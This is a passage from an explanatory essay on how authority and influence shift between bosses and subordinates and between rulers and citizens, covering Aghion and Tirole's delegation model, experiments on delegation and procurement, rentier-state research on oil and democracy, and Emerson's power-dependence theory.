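With a cost of 5, the boss has formal authority over every decision but makes an informed choice only 13% of the time. Most of the real authority has passed to the subordinate, much as the cooperative's board came to approve whatever the manager proposed. The boss would even do slightly better by giving the formal authority away (0.396 against 0.390).

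When the boss's cost is 1.05, the subordinate's proposal decides the matter in only one case in 200. The boss's cost has fallen by just 16%, but the subordinate's effort has fallen by about three-quarters. If the subordinate's effort had stayed at 0.24, the boss's effort would have risen only to 0.84. It rises further, to 0.92, because each side reacts to the other.

The decisions get better in one respect, because at least one of the two knows the options 93% of the time, compared with 78% when their costs are equal. The subordinate's payoff also rises, from 0.39 to 0.46, because the boss's favourite option suits the subordinate half the time and the subordinate no longer spends effort on wasted searches. The subordinate would be worse off only if β were below about 0.15.

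So people who give up influence this way may be right to do so. The danger is that their welfare now depends almost entirely on how well the boss's aims match their own. In the model, both sides know α and β from the start and neither changes. In a real organisation, people who have stopped looking into decisions would presumably be slow to notice if the match got worse.

The last row of the table shows how measuring real authority from outside can go wrong. The boss who dominates most also rejects the fewest proposals, because the subordinate makes hardly any. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates is misleading unless one corrects for this self-censorship.

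### Which decisions the centre gives away

A boss may also delegate to keep people willing to work there. Aghion and Tirole find that, leaving effort aside, the boss should then compare what each side would lose by letting the other choose. The boss would lose B(1 − α) and the subordinate would lose b(1 − β). The boss keeps a decision if the boss's loss is large relative to the subordinate's.

People therefore tend to receive authority over matters that mean little to the boss and a lot to them, such as their clothes and hairstyle. The boss tends to keep a decision if the boss has a lot at stake, if the subordinate's choice would suit the boss badly (a low α), or if the boss's choice would suit the subordinate well (a high β). Aghion and Tirole add that a boss should keep decisions that the boss understands well from experience, because the subordinate's initiative contributes little there.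 A central actor could thus delegate many powers but few of the decisions it cares about.

### Overload, urgency and restraint

Even a competent boss can have a high cost of finding things out if they supervise many people. Suppose the boss's cost is the original 1.25, but the boss supervises four identical subordinates and the cost depends on the total effort spent on all of them. Extra effort on any one subordinate then costs as much as it would for a boss with one subordinate and a cost of 5. The boss puts 0.13 into checking each subordinate, and each subordinate works at 0.70.

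Aghion and Tirole call an organisation overloaded if one more employee, working just as the others do, would reduce its profit. They show that some overload is always the best choice in their model, because a boss with too many people to supervise can credibly promise not to interfere. A promise to play golf would not be credible, because the boss would give up the game whenever a project was worth looking into.

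The boss may also divide attention unevenly. In the example with four subordinates, the boss could focus entirely on one, who would then work at only 0.24, and leave the other three alone to work at 0.80.

Urgency has a similar effect to overload. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week spent checking the proposal is a week of lost sales. The boss approves it after a brief investigation, or without one if the two sides' aims are close enough.

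Bosses can also restrain themselves. A patient boss with many subordinates may let small matters go to build a reputation for intervening only in important ones. Or the rules can let subordinates start a project without approval and make it hard for the boss to stop. The boss then steps in only when the damage would be large, and subordinates keep more initiative than if they had needed permission.

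Most of these protections depend on the centre's attention being scarce, so they weaken if the centre can find things out more easily. A later section extends the model to AI for this reason. But scarce attention at the top helps only people who want to act on their own ideas, and members who rely on their board to check the manager are worse off when the board is overloaded.

### Who gains from whose ignorance

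A subordinate could make the boss's investigation slightly easier by handing over well-organised files. The boss would then search a little more. In the extra cases where the boss finds the answer, the subordinate gets βb from the boss's favourite. If the boss had not found it, the subordinate would have expected eb, the benefit of the subordinate's own favourite (b) times the chance of knowing which one it is (e). The subordinate therefore gains from handing over the files only if β is greater than e.

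In the worked example, β is 0.5. A discouraged subordinate, with an effort of 0.24 or 0.06, should share the files, because a well-informed boss is the best hope of anything useful happening. A subordinate with an effort of 0.70 should withhold them. The subordinate's best choice changes when the boss's cost is 2. A boss who already knows a lot therefore gets help learning more, while an overloaded boss doesn't. Both situations tend to reinforce themselves.

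The same reasoning applies to an adviser when other people make the final decision. The cooperative's manager gains from better-informed members only if the members' choice would be worth enough to the manager. Its average value, as a fraction of the value of the manager's own favourite, must be higher than the probability that the manager knows the options. After ten years the manager nearly always knows them, so the manager does better if the members stay ignorant, unless the two sides want almost the same things. The manager can keep them ignorant without lying, by leaving the accounts in a form that nobody else finds easy to read.

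### A laboratory test

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a computer game and ran it with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Each pair, a boss and a subordinate, saw 36 cards. One lay face up and gave both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, 33 were worth nothing, one was the boss's favourite and one was the subordinate's.

The boss first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give that right to the subordinate. Each player then chose an effort level between 0 and 100, which was their percentage chance of seeing what every card was worth. The cost rose with the square of the effort, up to 25 points. The player without the right to choose recommended a card, and the other player chose one. In the main experiment, they played ten rounds with randomly changing partners, so nobody could build a reputation for restraint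 with any one partner.

Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite and either 20 or 35 from the other player's. The four treatments covered the four possible combinations for the two players. A boss who wanted to maximise income should have kept the right to choose if the subordinate's favourite earned the boss 20, and delegated if it earned the boss 35.

Much of the behaviour fitted the model. Bosses who kept the right to decide always chose their own favourite if they had seen the cards, and followed the recommendation 94% of the time if they had not. When keeping that right was the better choice, bosses gave it away in only 14% to 16% of rounds.

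But where delegation was profitable, bosses delegated in only 35.5% of rounds in one treatment and 42.7% in the other. Those who did delegate earned 30% and 45% more on average than those who did not. Practice helped only somewhat, with the rate levelling off at 56.5% in a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating.

Being overruled seems to be part of the explanation. After delegating, a boss earned the same amount from the subordinate's favourite whether or not the boss had seen the cards. But bosses who had seen them and watched the subordinate choose an option other than the one they preferred were less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to regret, since these bosses knew what they could have earned by keeping the right to decide.

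The subordinates gave up more often than the model predicts, choosing zero effort in 28.5% to 50.3% of their decisions, depending on the treatment. Zero is the best choice only if a subordinate is certain that the boss will see the cards. In the treatment where each favourite paid the other player 20, bosses who kept the right chose an average effort of 66. Raising effort from 0 to 5 would have cost a subordinate 0.06 points and brought in about half a point. Even so, between 18% and 33% of the subordinates in each treatment chose zero in nine or all ten rounds.

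The subordinates who chose zero effort do not seem to have misunderstood the game. Most also stated what they would do if they had the right to choose, and those who had chosen zero as subordinates then chose about as much effort as everybody else. In the same treatment, subordinates' effort averaged 14 without the right to choose and 68 with it, compared with predictions of 25 and 55.

The experiment gives good evidence that having authority makes people work harder on decisions and that lacking it discourages many people. The evidence for the model's mechanism is weaker. Under the model, a subordinate who expected ten more points of effort from the boss should have cut back by six, but the actual reduction was only 1.6. Players earned nothing for guessing the boss's effort correctly, so some may have guessed carelessly, which would hide part of the true response. But many subordinates may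 have reacted more to lacking the right to decide than to the chance that the boss would use it. If so, a boss who stopped checking would not restore their initiative as readily as the worked example implies.

People also seem to care about how the boss's choices treat them. This should not affect effort in the model, where β is missing from both conditions when the boss is in charge. In the experiment, though, subordinates chose zero effort more often when the boss's favourite paid them 20 instead of 35 (49% against 39% in one pair of treatments, and 50% against 28.5% in the other). Bosses also worked harder when the payment was 20, which may explain part of the difference.

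*Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority* (Herz and Zihlmann, 2024) tested this point with the same game. When the boss kept the right to choose and the boss's preferred option paid subordinates less, subordinates worked about 7% less, although the reward for their own effort had not changed. They also thought it less legitimate for the boss to keep that right, and those whose belief in its legitimacy fell most tended to cut their effort most. A centre that people regard as fair may therefore discourage them less than an equally well-informed one that they resent.

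### Procurement officers in Pakistan

Students playing for small sums may behave differently from people doing their jobs. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 officers who buy supplies for public offices. An officer finds a vendor and takes delivery, but needs approval from the district branch of the Accountant General's office before paying. This monitor can delay the payment by asking for more documents. Officers said that incomplete paperwork would hurt their careers more often than overpaying would.

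The researchers randomly assigned offices to four groups. In the first, officers got more autonomy. They could spend 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, about a tenth of an average officer's budget, without prior approval, and they received an official list of the documents that the monitor could demand. The second group got performance pay, with bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. The third group got both, and the fourth got neither. The researchers then compared more than 20,000 purchases of standard goods such as printing paper, adjusting for the exact type of item.

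Autonomy reduced prices by about 9% without changing what the officers bought. Performance pay alone reduced them by 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Officers with autonomy also reported spending 16% more of their time on procurement. The researchers found no sign that the extra freedom led to more cases of extreme overpayment.

The effects of autonomy and performance pay depended heavily on the monitor. Unspent budgets lapse at the end of the financial year, so Bandiera and colleagues used the share of purchases approved only in the last month as a sign of a monitor who delays. Autonomy had no effect on prices where that share was below 22%, but it reduced them substantially where monitors were slow. Under slow monitors, the officers' extra time accounts for roughly 62% of the fall in prices. Performance pay reduced prices by about 6% under prompt monitors and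 had no effect where monitors left more than 48% of approvals to the last month.

This fits a broad reading of the condition (1 − E)b = g_A′(e). Performance pay raises b, the reward for a good result, but a higher reward does little to motivate people whose work is unlikely to affect the result. Autonomy makes their work more likely to affect it.

But the experiment does not show a well-informed centre discouraging the people below it, because the monitors knew no more about the market than the officers did. Bandiera and colleagues explain their findings mainly by monitors holding up payments, because they were slow or perhaps because they wanted bribes. Where monitors were prompt, they had the same formal power to refuse, but freeing officers from some of that power achieved nothing. This suggests that a veto from above is not discouraging in itself. However, the comparison between slow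 and prompt monitors deserves some caution, because the researchers had not planned it before the experiment began.

### When the boss's effort helps

Checking can improve people's work if everyone already knows what counts as misconduct. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with *monitoring models*, in which a boss looks for misconduct such as embezzlement and closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. A manager who repeats the committee's search for a good boiler and ignores its answer makes that search pointless, but an auditor who inspects the cooperative's repair fund for theft does not.

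A boss can also add to a subordinate's work instead of replacing it. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, give the example of Apple in the early 2000s. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one, yet designers often described such interventions as motivating. In the paper's model, the subordinate comes up with an idea and the boss then investigates whether it is good.

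Suppose a designer has ten ideas. If the company used them, seven would each benefit the designer by 1 and three would each harm the designer by 1, but the designer cannot tell which is which. If the company uses them all, an idea is worth 0.4 to the designer on average. If the boss finds and rejects the three bad ones, the average rises to 0.7, so the designer has more reason to look for ideas. If the boss also rejects two of the good ones to save money, the average is 0.5, which is still above 0.4. The boss discourages the designer only by rejecting at least four of the good ones, which lowers the average to 0.3 or less.

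More generally, a more involved boss motivates people if the ideas the boss would reject would, taken together, have harmed them. In that case, delegation can backfire, because a boss without the last word has less reason to investigate. Orzach and Quist also find that a profit-maximising boss delegates only when this increases the subordinate's effort. Evidence from organisations that chose to delegate will therefore tend to overstate how motivating delegation would be elsewhere.

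In *Empowerment in Teams* (2022), the same two economists found another complication, which arises when two subordinates depend on each other's work. If the boss gives one of them the final say, that person will go ahead only if their own search has succeeded. If it fails, the other's work is wasted, so the second person may try less, which can discourage the first as well.

This is theory illustrated by one company, so it does not show how common motivating bosses are. But it does narrow the claim that a well-informed centre discourages everyone else. The claim holds where the centre's knowledge makes other people's work redundant and their aims differ enough from the centre's that being overruled hurts them. A manager who spots a fault that the committee missed, and then lets the committee choose again, may well encourage it to keep comparing boilers.

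Aghion and Tirole's model also leaves out lasting loss of skill. If the boss's cost rose from 1.05 to 5, the subordinate's effort would immediately return from 0.06 to 0.70, even after years of doing almost nothing. A repairs committee that had not compared boilers for ten years would probably take longer to recover.

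## Rulers who do not need their people's taxes

After the cooperative's reserve fund replaced the repair levy, the manager had less reason to win the members over, and the members had less reason to come to meetings. Political scientists make the same two claims about rulers and citizens in a *rentier state*, a state funded mostly by income other than taxes on its people, such as oil revenue. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a ruler with oil money can ignore citizens who are watching closely, and citizens can stop watching even when the ruler still needs their taxes.

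### The argument, premise by premise

The economist Hossein Mahdavy popularised the term "rentier state" in *The Patterns and Problems of Economic Development in Rentier States* (1970), a study centred on Iran. He applied it to states that regularly receive large payments from abroad, such as oil royalties or canal fees. Their governments can expand services without heavy taxes, which makes them unusually independent of the people they govern.

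In *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani, Hazem Beblawi added that only a few people produce the income, while most only distribute or spend it, and that the government receives it first. Luciani distinguished *production states*, which fund themselves by taxing their economies, from *allocation states*, which mostly hand out money from abroad. He thought that people in an allocation state who want a larger share do better to seek favours for themselves than to join others in demanding a new system.

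The argument has four premises:

1. The state gets most of its money from a source that does not depend on its people's work or consent.
2. It therefore taxes them little.
3. A ruler who does not need their taxes does not have to offer them anything in return.
4. People who pay little tax have little reason to watch how the ruler spends the money.

Governments with outside income do not always even lower taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them a windfall from natural resources. The districts that received the windfall spent more but did not lower local taxes. However, Indonesian districts raise only a small part of their revenue themselves, so they had little tax to cut.

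Elsewhere, taxes have moved as the argument predicts. Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980, soon after oil money began to arrive. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) describes the reverse in the Congolese province of Kasaï Central, which lost a diamond-rich territory when the country split up its provinces in 2015. The finance minister put the fall in revenue at 40%. The governor then turned to a property tax that the government had never seriously tried to collect from households.

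### What a ruler gives up by bargaining

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien modelled the third premise in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985). In their model, a ruler wants revenue, and some taxpayers can reduce it by hiding or moving their property. The ruler therefore gains by adopting policies that those taxpayers like. Taxpayers have more influence when their property is easier to move.

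A simplified example shows why oil matters. Suppose a ruler can collect £40 million a year by force. An assembly of taxpayers would agree to pay £100 million in return for control of a fifth of the whole budget. The table shows how much money the ruler would control in each case.

| Oil income | Ruler uses force | Ruler accepts the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| None | £40m | £80m |
| £100m | £140m | £160m |
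| £200m | £240m | £240m |
| £1,000m | £1,040m | £880m |

The ruler gains from the assembly only if oil brings in less than £200 million. If taxpayers could hide so much that the ruler could raise only £10 million by force, that limit would rise to £350 million. If they were farmers who could not hide their land, and the ruler could raise £85 million by force, the ruler would refuse the assembly even without oil.

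This result depends on the assembly getting a say over the oil money too. If the assembly controlled a fifth of the tax money and none of the oil money, the ruler would gain £40 million by accepting it, however much oil there was. So oil ends the bargain only if the ruler cannot confine the assembly to taxes, or is so rich that another £40 million hardly matters.

Many accounts attribute the growth of European parliaments to a bargain of this kind. In these accounts, rulers facing rising war costs began to tax their subjects systematically, and the subjects resisted until they won concessions. Weigel notes that the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis disputes these accounts, arguing that they underrate the coercion involved in taxation.

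*Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites another objection, from Michael Herb, who thinks the bargain mattered only in the medieval and early modern periods, when assemblies helped to administer taxes and could negotiate as a body. The objection is serious because a modern government can take income tax out of wages and add sales tax to prices without an assembly's help.

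Still, there is some modern evidence that taxes and representation go together. Michael Ross found in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government spending. A higher tax burden alone was not associated with this change. People may put up with high taxes, or with a ruler who never consults them, as long as they think they get enough in return.

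### The dispute over oil and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals were also associated with authoritarian rule, but exports of other commodities were not. This difference fits the rentier argument, since mineral income usually comes from a few sites that a government can control, whereas farm income is spread among many producers.

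Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments may use low taxes and patronage to reduce the pressure for democracy, they may spend the money on security forces, or growth from oil may fail to bring the social changes that usually help democracy. Only the first belongs to the rentier argument. Patronage does not require inattentive citizens, since a ruler might well pay people off because they are watching.

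Comparisons between countries are also limited because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Measuring dependence on oil as exports' share of the economy can mislead too. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, one from an economy of $20 billion and the other from an economy of $100 billion. Oil exports are 50% of the first economy and 10% of the second. If bad government kept the first country poor, then bad government raised its measured dependence on oil, rather than dependence on oil causing bad government.

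Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid these problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. This removes the influence of anything about a country that doesn't change, such as its geography or colonial past. They found no link between growing reliance and authoritarianism, and many of their estimates pointed to a benefit.

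Oil might work by preventing change, which this design would miss. A monarchy that was authoritarian before it found oil and has remained so shows no change, even if it would have become a democracy without oil. Haber and Menaldo knew this and also compared countries with others in their region that did not rely on resources. That comparison is reliable only to the extent that those neighbours show what would have happened without the resources.

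Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the study had averaged over two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry, and far more of the money reached them. Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after that change. Their reply fits the rentier argument, which is about the money a ruler receives, not the oil in the ground. But looking only at the later period leaves fewer years and fewer transitions to learn from.

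Later work has not settled the matter. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and several methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil went with less democracy on average, but this varied between regions. Pooling results reduces the risk of chance findings, but it cannot correct a flaw that most of the studies share. Ross's own review of the field, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), claims that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than the original article's title suggests.

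Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their peers, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy. Low taxes can therefore help or harm democracy, depending on who would otherwise have paid them.

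Another difficulty is that oil may keep dictators in power for reasons that have little to do with ordinary citizens. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that oil income protected dictatorships mainly against overthrow by rival authoritarian groups. Oil income was also associated with higher military spending. A ruler who uses oil money to keep the generals loyal will stay in power longer whether or not anybody pays tax.

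Studies of local government hold more constant, because towns in one country share national laws. Alvarado and colleagues review several from Latin America, in which windfalls increased corruption and patronage without improving public services, whereas extra tax revenue did improve services. This is probably the best evidence that the source of the money affects how officials behave. But windfalls also tend to be larger and less predictable than taxes, and either difference might explain some of the result.

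### Norway, Botswana and Alaska

Many people think that oil harms only countries whose institutions were already weak, and they usually cite Norway as a country with strong institutions that avoided the harm. Norway had a constitution from 1814, parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for both men and women by 1913, long before oil companies found its first major field in 1969. The state now puts its oil income into a fund, and since 2001 governments have followed a guideline of spending only about what the fund is expected to earn.

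But Norway never stopped taxing its people, who still pay some of the highest taxes in the world. Its history shows that a democracy can survive a great deal of oil, but not that it can survive a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers, because Norwegian governments have always needed them. Someone who credits Norway's institutions can reply that a less accountable government would have cut taxes and spent the oil money. That may be right, but one country isn't enough evidence to establish it.

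Botswana is a harder case for the rentier argument. It was very poor when it became independent in 1966, and prospectors found large diamond deposits a year later, but it has held regular elections throughout. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue in *An African Success Story* (2003) that it did well partly because of older Tswana institutions, under which chiefs had to face criticism in public assemblies.

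The same party won all of those elections until 2024, so for 58 years it was not easy to tell whether voters were satisfied or powerless. Voters then removed the party during a slump in diamond sales, and it left office peacefully, so they had evidently kept the power to dismiss their government. It is unclear whether they would have used that power while the diamond money was still coming in.

Alaska gives its residents a direct share of its mineral revenue. A 1976 constitutional amendment created a fund for part of that revenue, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Alaskans strongly defend the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed letting the government spend part of the fund's earnings.

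That did not give them control of it. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. Legislators now decide the amount in each year's budget. The dividend gives Alaskans a strong reason to watch one item of public spending, but not obviously the rest. Alaska is also weak evidence on whether oil undermines democracy, because the United States constitution would protect elections there in any case.

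People cite these three places because they turned out well, which makes them weak evidence for a general rule. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei studied a broader sample in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (2016). They found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of countries that were already democracies. Autocracies became more autocratic, except for the most entrenched ones, which hardly changed. This supports the view that earlier institutions matter a lot, although the differences may be due to other things that vary with institutions, such as wealth or education.

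### A first tax in Kananga

Researchers can sometimes randomise tax collection, though they cannot randomise oil wealth. Weigel did this with the government of Kasaï Central when it began collecting its property tax in 2016. In 253 of the 431 neighbourhoods of Kananga, the provincial capital, collectors went from door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a median household. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves.

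In both kinds of neighbourhood, one household in five received a flier about the campaign, so that any difference would come from the collectors' visits and not just from hearing about the tax. Violence later prevented the final survey in part of the city, and a few neighbourhoods contained no homes, so the analysis covered 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

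Congo had cancelled its elections, so Weigel studied two other forms of political participation. The provincial government held town hall meetings on taxes and spending, and set up a locked box in the city centre for anonymous evaluations of its work. Among people in untaxed neighbourhoods, 16% attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation. The tax campaign raised this share by 5 percentage points, or 31%. Participants spent about a day's household income on average, counting their fares and the value of their time. The effect had not faded after an average of eight months.

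This is strong evidence that asking people for tax can lead them to demand more from a government. The reason is less certain. People on the tax register took part more, whether or not they had paid. If they took part because they felt entitled to a return on their money, those who paid should have taken part more than those who did not.

Weigel considers two other explanations. People may have realised that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth influencing, or they may have been bargaining over taxes they had not yet paid. In most comments at the meetings, people asked for better services or a greater say in exchange for future payment. One speaker complained that the government ignored the erosion threatening local neighbourhoods and asked, "so why should we pay?"

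In *No participation without taxation?*, an early account of the experiment, Weigel argued for the explanation based on the government's capability. The published article keeps both explanations but finds bargaining more consistent with the evidence. Bargaining does not fully explain why people who had already paid also took part. The experiment did not randomise which households on a given street were registered, so the evidence on why people took part is much weaker than the evidence on the overall effect.

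The experiment has other limits. Weigel and Elie Kabue Ngindu, writing for the tax research centre ICTD, point out that most residents had never been asked for this tax before, so the effect might wear off as people get used to paying. Three-quarters of those who attended the meetings were men. People in taxed neighbourhoods also reported less contact with their local city chiefs, so some of the new engagement may have replaced that contact.

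More importantly for the rentier argument, neither group of neighbourhoods had a government funded by a windfall. The experiment shows what happens when a poor government starts to tax, which is not quite the reverse of a rich government ceasing to tax. It also did not test whether officials responded to the complaints.

### Indonesians who paid a tax for ten minutes

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) compared taxes with windfalls more directly, in an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. Canvassers visited them at home before an election for district head. They gave some people 10,000 rupiah (about $1). They gave the others 14,000 and then took back 4,000 as a simulated tax, so everyone ended up with the same amount.

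The canvassers next laid out money to represent the district's income per person. For the tax group, 40% of it came from the tax they had just paid. For the windfall group, the canvassers explained that 80% came from central government transfers and natural resources. Half of each group also learned how the district really spent its budget, including that only about 30% went directly to programmes and services for citizens.

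In the tax group, 81% said they wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% of the windfall group. Everyone could also walk to a mailbox, usually about ten minutes away, and return a postcard that either praised the district government or asked it to do better. Both groups returned about 78% of their postcards. Among people who had not seen the spending figures, those who had paid the tax were somewhat more likely to send a critical postcard.

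That difference disappeared among people who had seen the figures, with the windfall group minding the misuse of money just as much. This counts against the claim that untaxed people do not care. It suggests instead that they are slightly less likely to look for the facts, which a government with a windfall may not volunteer.

The true effect could be larger, because a few minutes with a small simulated tax is a weak version of paying tax for years. It could also be smaller, because people in Blora already paid some taxes and the canvassers had just drawn their attention to the subject. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse* entry, researchers reran the original code on the original data in 2022 and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

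### Whose money is it?

Perhaps what matters is whether people think public money is theirs, and paying tax is only one way they come to feel that. In *Owning It*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this with a game in Kampala, Uganda. A "leader" divided a fund of 10 units between themselves and a "citizen", who stated the smallest share they would accept. If the leader offered less, the citizen paid 1 unit and the leader lost 4. The citizen got nothing in return, so punishing the leader was purely a way to express disapproval.

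In one version, the citizen earned 10 units and paid 5 in tax, which the researchers doubled to make the fund. In others, the fund was a windfall. Taxed citizens demanded 0.42 units more on average. The researchers told some citizens that half of an oil fund was their own share, although they had never held it. These citizens demanded 0.44 units more than others who played with oil money, and a similar message about foreign aid raised demands by 0.40 units. Telling people only that oil was meant to belong to all Ugandans had no significant effect.

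In the game, then, a claim on the money worked as well as paying tax. But the game removed the main obstacle to political action, because each citizen faced one leader and a decision to punish always succeeded. In a large country, as Downs described, a single vote is unlikely to affect the outcome, and feeling like an owner does not change that.

To test whether the effect held outside the laboratory, the same researchers ran an experiment within a survey of 2,514 Ugandans. Interviewers told some of them how much oil or aid money the government had received, what an equal share would have been for their village and household, and what it could have bought. These people then planned how they would have spent their household's share. The exercise raised their sense of owning the money by about a third of a standard deviation, a moderate amount.

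They did not become noticeably more active. The researchers combined four actions into one score, including choosing an anti-corruption charity for a donation and paying for a text message to get information on government spending. Among the household heads the researchers had planned to analyse, the score rose by only 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil. Neither increase is clearly different from zero, but the sample was small enough that the study could have missed an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

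De la Cuesta and colleagues did find an effect of about 0.2 among people who doubted that they could influence politics. This result is tentative, because it was only marginally significant and they had predicted a larger effect among people who were confident of their influence. They suggest that learning about huge national budgets may have discouraged some participants and so offset the effect of ownership.

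Alvarado and colleagues had even more trouble creating a sense of ownership. In 2024 they interviewed 1,950 people in Peruvian districts that receive a share of mining revenue. They told people the size of the municipal budget and varied whether they described it as local taxes or mining money. People felt slightly more ownership of taxes than of mining money, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A message saying that the money came from villagers like them, or from their community's resources, raised their sense of ownership a little for taxes but had no clear effect for mining money.

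Neither message made people more likely to sign a request for a public meeting with the mayor or to give up a tenth of their payment to send the mayor a postcard. The researchers found more interest in monitoring the budget only when they narrowed the tax group to people who said they felt ownership, and those people may have been more interested from the start. Among people who received no message, only 22% were satisfied with how the municipality spent its budget, yet 11% paid to send the postcard. Some of the others may have thought complaining was useless, which the next section discusses.

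### When taxes make no difference

Other experiments cast doubt on whether taxpayers are more demanding. In *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments on large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. About half of the participants signed petitions or donated money to have government spending scrutinised, but they were no more willing to do so when the funds came from taxes than when they came from oil or aid. In related work, de la Cuesta and Milner found no evidence that aid prompted more demands than oil.

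*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) offers two explanations. People in these countries may already feel strongly that all public money is theirs. Or they may not notice their taxes, because much of what they pay is value-added tax hidden in prices. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (*Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, 2020) develop the second explanation and note that such indirect taxes now make up most tax revenue worldwide.

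The details of a tax also matter. In *Accountability and Taxation*, an online experiment by Ingrid Hoem Sjursen, people demanded more accountability only if they had both earned the money and held it before it went to the leader. A tax that an employer deducts before paying wages may not meet the second condition. If so, many people in tax-funded democracies lack the motive to demand accountability that taxpayers are supposed to have, yet those countries remain democratic.

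### A claim on the money and a hold over the ruler

The part of the argument about rulers seems better supported, at least in a modest form. Outside income probably helps authoritarian rulers stay in power, and it seems to make local officials worse at providing services. It has not been shown to turn established democracies into dictatorships. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from rulers not having to bargain with their people over taxes, since patronage and loyal soldiers could produce much of it.

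The experiment in Kananga is better designed than any of the cross-country studies, but it supports only the claim that taxation can make citizens more politically engaged. There is much less evidence that windfalls make them passive. Ghanaians and Ugandans were as ready to scrutinise oil money as taxes, and Indonesians who learned how their district spent its windfall objected as strongly as those who had paid a tax.

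People whose government gets its income from sources other than their taxes may lose influence even if they care as much as before about what it does. This practical disempowerment would result mostly from the government no longer needing them. Information campaigns alone would not restore their influence, because they might know exactly where the money went and still have nothing the ruler wants.

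People who feel that public money is theirs may care how it is spent even if they pay no tax. But the experiments so far give little sign that this feeling gets people to act outside a laboratory, and it cannot replace the power to refuse payment. The residents of Kananga could ask why they should pay tax because the government could not easily make them. Alaskans who dislike the budget can vote against the governor, but they cannot withhold the oil revenue.

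## Silence under a dominant owner: consent or defeat

*Quiescence* is the silence of people who have grievances but do not raise them. Many of the dissatisfied Peruvians who did not send their mayor a postcard may have been quiescent. Quiescence is hard to distinguish from contentment because contented people are silent too.

### Power as dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that it means little to call someone powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

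power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends on A more if B badly wants something A controls, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. The cooperative's members, for example, came to depend on their manager more than the manager depended on this particular job.

Each side's dependence has two parts, so Emerson deduced four ways to make an unequal relationship more equal:

1. **B wants less.** A child whose playmate has become bossy may lose interest in playing.
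2. **B finds alternatives.** Home builders who all depend on one lender will welcome a second.
3. **A comes to want more from B.** B usually achieves this by giving A status, since praise and prestige cost little to give.
4. **A loses alternatives.** Workers who form a union stop their employer from playing them off against each other.

Emerson distinguished all four from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker side changes its own values so that obeying hurts less. This relieves the strain without altering the balance of power, and leaves the weaker side open to the next demand. He suggested that the submissiveness of people in low castes, which would look like consent to an outsider, might arise this way.

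Wanting less can also look like consent. In one of Emerson's numerical examples, a group values its least important member at 1, and that member's dependence on the group is 5. If the member's dependence falls to 1, the two sides are equal. The group can no longer demand much, but the member has given up most of what they hoped to get from it. People can reduce their dependence on others for friendship or prestige more easily than for wages and housing.

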